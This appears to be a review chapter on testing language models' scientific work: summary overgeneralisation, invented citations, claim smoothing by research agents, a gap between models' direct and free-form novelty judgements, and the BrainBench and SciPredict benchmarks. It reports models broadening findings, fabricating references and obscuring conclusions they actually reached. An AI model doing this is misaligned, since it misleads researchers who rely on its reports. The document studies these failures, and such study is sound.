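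## Testing whether summaries and reviews match their sources

When summarizing a paper, a model must choose which facts to keep and how firmly to state them, whereas a question about a paper, like those in LABBench2, specifies which fact to look for. A summary of the tomato study could give the main result correctly but leave out that the fungus made no detectable difference at high salt. Reviews are harder still because the papers' findings may conflict, and the model has to describe what they show together.

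### Summaries of a single paper

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

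The study measures *overgeneralisation*, where a summary's conclusion is broader than its source's, by looking for three features of wording. The first is the *generic*, a statement about a whole category with no number or word such as "some" to limit it. An example is "The fungus strengthens tomato roots", as opposed to "the treated plants had roots 18% heavier". The second is the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people or plants studied. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The third is a recommendation. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for certain patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

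Two specialists marked each text as generalised if its conclusions had at least one of these features. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and largely agreed. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of those abstracts were generalised when the model was asked only for a summary and when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

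| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The changes mostly made conclusions broader. After the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened a restricted conclusion in 48 of the 100 summaries and narrowed a general one in 3.

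Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models overgeneralise more. That holds for Llama and, from a low starting rate, for Claude, although no Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts. But ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralised less than GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison also mixes models that the researchers ran with fixed settings and models they used through a chat website, where some settings are hidden.

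Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use a chat website usually can't change the temperature.

Asking for accuracy backfired for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. The request also left out scope and tense, which might explain why it didn't help but not why it made things worse. The study tried only one wording, and others might work better.

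### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. They compared these with 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and found that the odds of containing broad generalisations were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Their paper describes the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain such generalisations, and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* also says five times, but 4.85 is a ratio of odds rather than percentages.

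The odds of something are the share of cases where it happens divided by the share where it doesn't. Suppose 20% of the expert summaries have a generalised conclusion, the same share as in the medical abstracts. The experts' odds are then 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives the models odds of 1.21, which correspond to a share of 1.21 ÷ (1 + 1.21), or 55%. The models would therefore generalise 2.7 times as often as the experts. If the experts' share were 50%, the same odds ratio would give the models a share of 83%, which is 1.7 times the experts' share.

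The difference is even greater for large odds ratios. Llama 3.3's odds ratio against the abstracts was 39, but the share in the table rose from 20% to around 90%, or about 4.5-fold.

### When a broader sentence is a mistake

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that these features of wording do not show that a summary is wrong. Abstracts are short and cautious, but discussion sections routinely cover what the results might mean more widely, and readers may want a summary to include some of that. On this view, the study measures how closely a summary follows the text, not whether it misleads anyone. The features also flag some careful sentences, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that many of the broader claims contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests".

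Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalising is often justified and sometimes necessary, and they did not judge whether the models' broader claims were true. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to extend the findings, and that the scientists who did the research may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

The expert summaries are evidence that a summary can explain a study without broadening its conclusion. They have to be useful to busy doctors, yet they did not generalise significantly more often than the articles themselves. However, the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more.

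Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did not reliably produce the broader wording. This is a reason to repeat the study with newer models, but a trial on one paper can't show that the problem is gone.

The effect of the wording depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each participant saw some conclusions as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

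On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applied, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 lower than generics on average, and hedged ones 0.30 lower. The wording therefore changes how broad a finding sounds, but not by much. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. Scientists may therefore intend a generic more narrowly than the public or a model will interpret it.

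The models also preferred different wording. Among the people who chose a wording, 64% would report a typical finding with "this study suggests" and 6% with a bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses, while DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests".

These results weaken the case for one of the earlier study's suggestions, that developers make models summarise findings in the past tense. Laypeople still read past-tense conclusions broadly, and much more broadly than the experts did. Spitale and Germani (2026) propose a different remedy in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*. They want literature tools to report how much information a summary removed and how easily a reader can recover it.

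### Whether a citation exists and supports its sentence

A summary of one paper can be checked against that paper, but readers of a review depend on its citations. A cited paper may not exist, or it may not support the sentence that cites it. Even if every citation supports its sentence, the review's conclusion may ignore other results in the same papers. For example, a review that says "the fungus helps tomatoes in salty soil" could cite the tomato study's result at moderate salt and leave out its result at high salt.

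The easiest check is whether a cited source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to research questions. An address counted as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses. Between 5% and 18% didn't work, including real pages that had since gone offline. The archive is incomplete, so the method may count some real pages as invented.

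The ten systems use models from 2024 and 2025. In a further trial, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for checking web addresses. This reduced the share of confirmed dead links from 5–16% to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of the addresses, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment.

A citation with a working link can still contain wrong details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each got every detail right in only about half of their citation records.

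Researchers usually have another model judge whether a passage supports a sentence. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker.

Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. The most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. Much of the higher rate therefore comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. The checkers also disagreed about which citations to flag. When one of the three that give graded scores flagged a citation, another also flagged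 it only about 30% of the time. A figure for unsupported citations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker was used and how often it is wrong.

Errors become more common when a system combines sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three "deep research" systems, in which several model-run components search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. They checked sentences from each component against the material it had received. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. The component that wrote the final report made mistakes in 16.8%, 30.9% or 92.5%, depending on the system.

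Those mistakes include missing citations and unsupported statements. A low rate for single documents doesn't contradict Peters and Chin-Yee's findings, because a checker could accept "the fungus strengthens tomato roots" as supported by the tomato paper.

### Conclusions drawn from many papers

*Smoothing* means drawing a stronger or broader conclusion from several sources than they jointly support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures it with SmoothScore, a procedure in which a language model carries out each step.

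The first step is to pick out a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, and copy each one in the report's own words, along with any hedge, condition or contrast in the neighbouring text. Dropping a "may" at this step would make a careful report seem to overstate its conclusions.

Next, the model searches the full text of every cited document, once for evidence that supports the report's conclusion and once for evidence that a sceptic would raise. In the sceptical search, it separates findings that count against the conclusion from findings that only confirm a limitation already stated in the report. Otherwise, a report that included the fungus's failure at high salt as a limitation would lose marks for every study showing the same thing.

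The model then groups the evidence by topic. For the fungus, the topics might be root weight at moderate salt, root weight at high salt, and results in open fields. Grouping puts supporting and opposing findings on the same point side by side. For one conclusion about how developers will train reasoning models, the searches returned 61 supporting items and 77 opposing ones. Comparing these counts would not be enough to judge the conclusion, because some items may repeat a finding and some opposing items may not contradict the conclusion.

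Finally, GPT-5 scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, based on the smallest change that would make it fit the evidence. Suppose a report cites six greenhouse studies of the fungus on tomatoes. Four used moderately salty water, and three of those found heavier roots. The other two used very salty water and found no difference. None of the six measured the harvest.

| Score | Smallest change needed | Example of a conclusion |
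|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The fungus usually makes roots heavier at moderate salt but not at high salt |
| 2 | Add a caveat or exception | The fungus makes roots heavier at moderate salt |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison | The fungus makes roots heavier in salty soil |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion a lot or present it as mixed | The fungus protects tomato roots however salty the soil is |
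| 5 | Replace the conclusion | The fungus increases the tomato harvest in salty soil |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions, and the table shows the results for the largest set, 65 questions about AI research. The GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search, and the other three are deep research systems.

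| System | Average score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

Some of the smoothed conclusions combined separate findings. One report said using three efficiency techniques together would keep a large model fast, although each technique had worked only in particular settings and no cited study had tested the combination. Other conclusions extended a result beyond the conditions of the experiment or used words such as "definitively proves". Asking which of two approaches was more promising seemed to encourage smoothing, because the system had to justify a choice.

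To see whether people agree with GPT-5's scores, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini Deep Research. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher nearly as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

GPT-5 and the first researcher agreed less on what counts as misleading. The researcher gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that got a 3 or more from GPT-5, so the percentages in the table may be too high. The scores also depend a lot on the judge. Luna's conclusions averaged 1.71 from GPT-5, 1.96 from the first researcher and 2.88 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

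The ranking of these three systems is more reliable, because the researcher and all the model judges put them in the same order. The check did not include any Claude system, so the finding that OpenAI's models smooth less than Anthropic's depends on an OpenAI judge, which may give higher scores to text from its own model family.

Smoothing occurs partly because the systems barely read their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on short search excerpts, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write new reports, giving them the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

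| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the smoothing, and not by making the reports shorter. This result is more encouraging than that of Peters and Chin-Yee's study, in which asking for accuracy failed. The instructions here were more specific and the models were newer, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

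SmoothScore compares a conclusion only with the documents the report cites, so a system that found only favourable studies could score 1 with a conclusion that most experts would reject. Detecting this error would require knowing what else researchers have published.

### Whether anyone has studied a question

Researchers also ask models whether a question is still open, which requires them to identify what the literature lacks. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from papers accepted at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and the models could not find them by searching. Peer reviewers had accepted the work as new, so the right answer to each question was that nobody had studied it yet.

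Zyskind asked each model about every question in two ways. In one session, the model gave an ordinary answer, as it would to a researcher checking the literature before starting a project. In another, it had to say yes or no when asked whether the question had been studied, using the papers it had retrieved for the ordinary answer. Two other models labelled each ordinary answer as studied, open or hedged. An answer counted as open only if it plainly stated that the question was open and its description of earlier work was consistent with that.

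One question was whether a language model can use a few of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open," but in the yes-or-no session it answered no. The paper it had cited tested different privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

The *reporting gap* measures the difference between the two kinds of answer:

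reporting gap = 100 × [Pr(J = NO) − Pr(C = open)]

J is the yes-or-no judgement and C is the label on the ordinary answer. Pr(J = NO) is the share of questions that the model judges unstudied, and Pr(C = open) is the share that it plainly calls open in its ordinary answer.

| Model | Judged unstudied | Plainly called open | Reporting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
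| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

Because all 40 questions were open, a model that always answered no would score 100% in the first column. Zyskind therefore also used a set that mixed studied and open questions. The models' accuracy on this set was between 89% and 99%, with both kinds weighted equally. The ordinary answers were also much clearer when a question had been studied. At least 88% of the time, models given the paper that answered a question stated plainly that it had been answered.

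Hedging is sometimes useful because a researcher needs to know about closely related work, so a strict label can count a helpful answer as a failure. But many of the answers misdescribed that work. In 43 cases, an answer implied that a cited paper had studied the whole question or all but one part of it. A separate check by GPT-6 Astra found that 34 of these claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers themselves, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims.

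The models usually had the full text for those checks, so they may have corrected some claims only because they had read more. The reporting gap is better evidence that a model can reach the right conclusion from its sources and still obscure it when writing freely, since both kinds of answer drew on the same papers. A misleading review is therefore weak evidence that the model misread the papers, and a correct answer to a direct question does little to show that the model's review will be faithful.

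The hedging seems to come largely from closely related papers. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic in another test, GPT-6 Astra's hedging fell from 70% to 18% of answers, though the model still classified 95% of the questions as open in its yes-or-no judgements. Hedging fell much less for the Claude models, perhaps because they recalled most of the missing papers.

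Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers, and the more capable models had larger gaps. The Spearman rank correlation between a model's gap and its score on Artificial Analysis's general capability index was 0.81. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a weak model that wrongly judges that open questions have already been studied cannot have a large gap. But the more capable models also called open questions open less often, with a correlation of −0.75 on the 40 conference questions. Among the 16 current models alone, the correlation between capability and the gap was lower, at 0.59, and less certain.

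Zyskind's remedy is a fixed template that assembles the answer from the model's own judgements. It gives the yes-or-no verdict first, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly called the question open from 8% to 95%. In a test where all six models had the same papers, the template raised the average share from 52% to 92%. Just asking the models to begin with their verdict raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled.

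The template also repeats any mistake in the verdict. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 judged only 85% of the questions to be unstudied, and its rebuilt answers described exactly 85% as open.

It is less clear how much the original hedging would affect a researcher's plans. Zyskind had other models read the answers and recommend what to do. The models advised explaining how the project differed from earlier work for 84% of the answers that did not plainly call the question open, and for 23% of the answers that did. They recommended dropping the project after only one answer in 240.

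## Predicting a result by choosing between two abstracts

A model's answer to an open question is a prediction, and nobody can check it until a laboratory does the study. BrainBench avoids the wait by using finished neuroscience studies. For each one, the test-taker has to pick the real abstract over a copy with a false result.

Luo and colleagues published the test online in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2024, and it appeared in a 2025 issue. On average, the models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time, while neuroscientists did so 63.4% of the time. The newest of the 15 models, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

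### Altering the result

All the abstracts come from 2023 papers in the *Journal of Neuroscience* and cover its five sections, which range from cells and molecules to behaviour. For 200 of them, neuroscientists among the paper's co-authors wrote the false version. They left the background and methods alone and changed only as much as needed to give the study a substantially different result, for example by reversing an increase or swapping the roles of two brain regions.

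An editor could swap the two salt levels in the tomato paper's abstract, so that it reports roots 18% heavier at high salt and no detectable difference at moderate salt. The editor would also have to change the conclusion to say that the fungus may help in very salty soil. Otherwise the conclusion would contradict the results, and a reader could spot the false version without knowing anything about plants.

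Editors also can't replace a finding with one that may be true as well. Luo and colleagues describe a brain-imaging abstract that mentions the hippocampus but not the striatum. The striatum may have been active too, so swapping one for the other might not make the abstract false. Similarly, changing "heavier roots" to "taller stems" would be a bad edit because the treated tomatoes may have had both. An editor who changes "decline" to "enhancement" also has to change the "a" before it to "an", because a mismatched article would give the answer away.

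Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same rules and had it write another 100 items. Their instructions listed its past mistakes, such as altering unimportant findings and contradicting the abstract's conclusion. Eight of GPT-4's items matched the human versions word for word. Human experts and GPT-4 then checked both sets of items.

The main results use only the 200 human-made items. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which uses GPT-4's items to study ways of combining human and model answers, reports that models also beat people on those items, but by a smaller margin.

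### Scoring by perplexity

Luo and colleagues gave each version of the abstract to a model separately, after a sentence telling it that it was a neuroscientist, and used the model's token probabilities to measure how surprising the text was. The models never had to state which abstract was real. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a text is unsurprising if the tokens that actually come next have high probabilities.

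The measure is called *perplexity*:

PPL(X) = exp[ −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here X is the abstract, t is the number of tokens in it, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives token i after reading the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. Because it uses an average, an abstract doesn't score worse just for being longer. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

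The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice:

choice = original if PPL(original) < PPL(altered), otherwise altered

Suppose the real tomato abstract has 200 tokens and a perplexity of 8.00. Its average negative log-probability is log 8, or 2.079, so the total is 415.9. The altered abstract differs in three tokens, and the model gives each of them half the probability of the token it replaced. Halving a token's probability adds log 2, or 0.693, to the total, so the three changes raise it by 2.1 to 418.0. Dividing by 200 gives 2.090, and the perplexity is exp(2.090), or 8.08. The real abstract has the lower perplexity, so the model gets the item right by a margin of 0.08.

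Real margins can be just as narrow. Luo and colleagues chart three examples for Mistral 7B, with margins ranging from less than 0.1 to about 0.5.

The tomato calculation leaves out how a changed word alters the probabilities of the words after it. Luo and colleagues tracked this effect for one model. At the first changed word, the altered version was ahead in 29% of the abstracts, but in about two thirds of those the original was ahead by the end. In another 8% of the abstracts, the original was ahead at first but behind by the end.

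### How models and experts scored

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. They excluded 31 who failed simple check questions, never gave a confidence or expertise rating, or admitted cheating. The remaining 171 were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, and had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience research.

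Each participant judged nine abstracts, six altered by people and three by GPT-4. The words that differed between the two versions appeared in two colours, and one click selected all the words of one colour. After each choice, participants rated their confidence and their expertise on the topic, and reported whether they had already come across the study. Luo and colleagues excluded answers about studies that participants recognised and answers given in under five seconds.

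All 15 models beat the experts' average of 63.4%, and the models' average was higher than the experts' in all five areas of neuroscience. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of answers to each item from people who rated their own expertise highest, human accuracy rose to 66.2%. These were about 200 answers, too few to be confident that the rise is real. Some came from people who rated their expertise at only around 50 out of 100, so the result doesn't show how well leading specialists would do on their own topics.

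Among the 15 models, those with about 7 billion weights did roughly as well as those with up to 180 billion. Luo and colleagues also tested several smaller models, which the table compares with some of the other results.

| Test-taker | Number of weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained only on neuroscience | 124 million | 63% |
| Human experts | – | 63.4% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
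| GPT-2 large, trained only on neuroscience | 774 million | 72% |
| Average of the 15 main models | About 7 to 180 billion | 81.4% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 83% |

Phi-3 scored far above TinyLlama and level with much larger models. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the training data Microsoft selected. Small differences in the table don't mean much, because each item is worth half a percentage point and chance could easily move a model's score by two or three points.

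### Difficulty and confidence

The models and the experts mostly struggled with different items. Luo and colleagues ranked the 200 items by difficulty, once for the experts and once for each model. An item was easy for the experts if most of them got it right, and easy for a model if the altered abstract had a much higher perplexity than the original. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. On GPT-4's items, the averages were 0.83 and 0.27.

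Only about five people answered each item, so the human ranking is noisy, which lowers the correlation. But even if noise made up half the variance in the experts' item scores, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.15 to about 0.21. The agreement between models is less impressive than it looks, because the 15 models come from four families and six of them are chat versions of others on the list.

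Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the absolute difference between the perplexities of the two versions of an abstract. They sorted each model's items by this difference, divided them into 20 equal groups and calculated the accuracy in each group. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, as it did for the experts.

Luo and colleagues describe the models as well calibrated on this basis. The result shows that the models are more likely to be right when the perplexity gap is larger. But calibration often means, more strictly, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A perplexity gap of 0.08 isn't a percentage, so testing for this would require converting gaps into percentages and then checking the conversion on new items.

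### Training on neuroscience papers

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve Mistral 7B by training it further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience abstracts and articles, published in 100 journals between 2002 and 2022. To save computing, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones, in this case equal to 8% of the model's size. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 86%, three percentage points more than Mistral 7B.

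On 200 items, a three-point improvement is a net gain of six correct choices. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their statistical test compared the perplexities of the real abstracts before and after the extra training, not the number of correct choices. Training on neuroscience should lower the perplexity of the field's writing in general, including the altered abstracts. The test therefore shows that the model adapted to neuroscience writing, but the gain in accuracy could still be partly luck.

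A much smaller model can match the experts. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 design, on the same neuroscience papers and nothing else. It scored 63%. To reach that score, they replaced GPT-2's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, with one built from neuroscience papers. The new tokeniser kept more of the field's terms whole, so the model could take in more of an abstract at once. Training from scratch worked less well with the standard tokeniser.

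Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, then trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with the characters in reverse order, so that "heavier roots" became "stoor reivaeh", and tested them on BrainBench abstracts reversed in the same way. The backward models did at least as well as the forward ones, and the largest backward model beat the experts. The backward models' rankings of difficulty had an average correlation of 0.05 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.13 for the forward models.

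A passage has the same overall probability whether one calculates it starting from the first character or the last, so a perfect model would do equally well in either direction. The backward models had higher perplexities than the forward ones, but they could still tell the two versions apart.

Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that these models are general pattern learners and warn against treating their success as a sign of human-like thinking. Luo, Sun and Love suggest that many discoveries may largely repeat noisy signals already in decades of literature. If so, the models' predictions are genuine, and neuroscience results are more predictable than neuroscientists realise. But the small models could also have got their scores because part of the task is easier than predicting an experiment.

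### What the choice leaves out

Choosing between two abstracts may be easier than predicting a result from scratch, partly because the test-taker only has to recognise the result. A botanist planning the tomato experiment has no pair of abstracts to compare. The fungus might help at both salt levels or at neither, or it might harm the plants, and the effect could be of any size. BrainBench narrows these possibilities to two, one of which is always what the researchers reported.

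Random guessing between two abstracts scores 50%. If test-takers knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, the models' score of 81.4% would mean they knew about 63% of the answers, and the experts' 63.4% would mean they knew about 27%. On this assumption, the models' lead is larger than in the raw scores, but the models are also further from being able to predict most experiments.

The background sentences may help too, because the researchers wrote them after they had the result. Suppose the tomato abstract begins by mentioning that the fungus grows poorly in strong brine. The researchers might have added this only because the treatment failed at high salt. If it had succeeded, they might have begun with the fungus's ability to survive in salty places. BrainBench's editors don't change the background, so each altered abstract keeps an introduction that the researchers wrote for a different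 result.

Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they received only the altered sentences, and concluded that the models use the background and methods. That seems right, but the drop would occur whether a model worked out the result from the methods or picked up hints in the introduction. Testers could avoid these hints by using text written before the result was known, such as the preregistrations in Vivalt's economics test.

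A published rebuttal of BrainBench is hard to find, but Luo and colleagues discuss some of its limits. They describe choosing between two results as one step towards more useful systems, which would generate possible results for a planned study and judge how likely each one is. This is a fair reason to start with a simple test, but it doesn't address the hints in the background, which could also help a model that writes its own predictions from a published abstract.

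The scoring rule also favours expected results, since it always picks the less surprising version. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses the perplexity of abstracts to measure how surprising a paper's science is. If a study overturns what the literature suggests, the false abstract may well have the lower perplexity, in which case the model will get the item wrong. The 81.4% average doesn't show how often this happens.

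Luo and colleagues recognise that relying on such predictions could be dangerous for scientists. A researcher could abandon a study because a model predicts a different result, when that prediction reflects an error or a gap in the literature and the study might have led to a breakthrough. A result that a model predicts with high confidence, by contrast, may be only a small advance.

Wording can also affect perplexity. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* reports that rephrasing an idea changed the perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. That change is small when comparing one paper with another, but it could exceed the margin of about 0.1 that decides some BrainBench items. BrainBench reduces this problem by keeping nearly all the wording the same in both versions of an abstract. The altered words can still be more or less common than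 the originals for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

### Other fields and newer models

Luo and colleagues offer the method as a template for other fields that depend on a large literature, and nothing in it is specific to neuroscience. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) applies the method to research on cleaning water with microbes, using small models that can run on a local computer. It pairs each real abstract with an altered one and takes the option with the lower perplexity as the model's prediction. Unlike BrainBench, it places the abstracts in a multiple-choice template. It also records exact ties separately, while Luo and colleagues count them as wrong answers.

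*Tampered ML* (2026) also uses pairs, but it tests whether a model can recognise a good experiment rather than predict its result. Each item takes a study from a highly rated machine-learning paper, and the model has to judge between the original design and a version with a flaw added.

*Tampered ML* acknowledges limitations that apply to much of this kind of work. Language models wrote and screened its items, and people checked only some of the pairs, so the models' mistakes may have shaped the benchmark. Highly rated papers also tend to be clearly written, which may make an inserted change easier to spot. BrainBench depends less on model-written text because people made the alterations behind its main results, but an awkward edit by a person could in principle still help a model choose correctly.

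Testing current models on BrainBench is difficult because a model with a cutoff in 2025 or 2026 may have been trained on the benchmark's papers and on later papers citing them. This was much less of a concern for the original models. Galactica, Llama 2 and Falcon all had cutoffs in 2022, though Mistral's is unknown. Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the items and found no sign that they had.

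The scoring rule is another obstacle, because computing perplexity requires the probability of every token in the abstract. Luo and colleagues could obtain these probabilities only because they had access to the models' weights, and the developers of the leading commercial models don't release their models' weights. A tester could instead prompt such a model to pick the real abstract, but Luo and colleagues warn that its answers may be less reliable than the underlying probabilities. Scores from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

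Scoring by perplexity also gives the model no chance to reason, because the model writes nothing before the program compares the two numbers. Current models often work through a problem at length before answering. In 2024, Luo and colleagues suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not help with neuroscience, because they thought prediction there depended on many noisy, intertwined signals rather than on deduction. They left this for later tests.

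Updating BrainBench would require open models and abstracts published after those models' training cutoffs. Luo and colleagues recommend updating such benchmarks regularly. A language model could probably do much of the rewriting, since GPT-4 has already produced 100 items, but human experts would still have to check the new ones.

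## Predicting the outcomes of laboratory experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers. The benchmark comes closer than BrainBench to the situation of a scientist planning an experiment, who has only the procedure to work from. It has 405 questions about real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025.

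### What SciPredict tells the model

For each question, specialists read a paper and described how the researchers set up the experiment and what they measured. The model receives this description and a question about the result. It can't search the web, where it might find the paper.

In one experiment, researchers gave brown and white-faced capuchin monkeys puzzle boxes containing apple and recorded how many monkeys of each species would feed close together. The model has to choose among four statements about which species was more tolerant of company and which was better at the puzzles. The brown capuchins were more tolerant and solved the puzzles better.

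Other questions require a written answer. One is about what happens to a beam of cold rubidium atoms when researchers increase the power of the trap that produces it. The specialists wrote a marking rubric with two criteria for this question: the flow of atoms increases, and the temperature hardly changes. Gemini 3 Pro marks the answers, and an answer must meet every criterion to count as correct. A question about fear in mice has seven criteria, so an answer that meets only six of them is marked wrong.

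The remaining questions require a numerical answer, and the specialists set a range of acceptable answers for each. Some ranges are proportionally much wider than others. The range for the drift of a light modulator over 16 minutes is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. For the time charge takes to rearrange in a light-absorbing electrode, it is 0.0022 ± 0.002 seconds, so the highest acceptable answer is 21 times the lowest.

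### Accuracy and background knowledge

The 15 models answered between about 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. A separate group of specialists got about 20% right on questions close to their own fields. Around 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, with three or four options, so someone who guessed at random on those and got nothing else right would score a little over 10% on the whole set.

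The experts did much worse in chemistry (9%) than in biology (23%) or physics (26%). Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 24% to 26% in all three. Its lead over the experts is about 20 questions, about 18 of them in chemistry.

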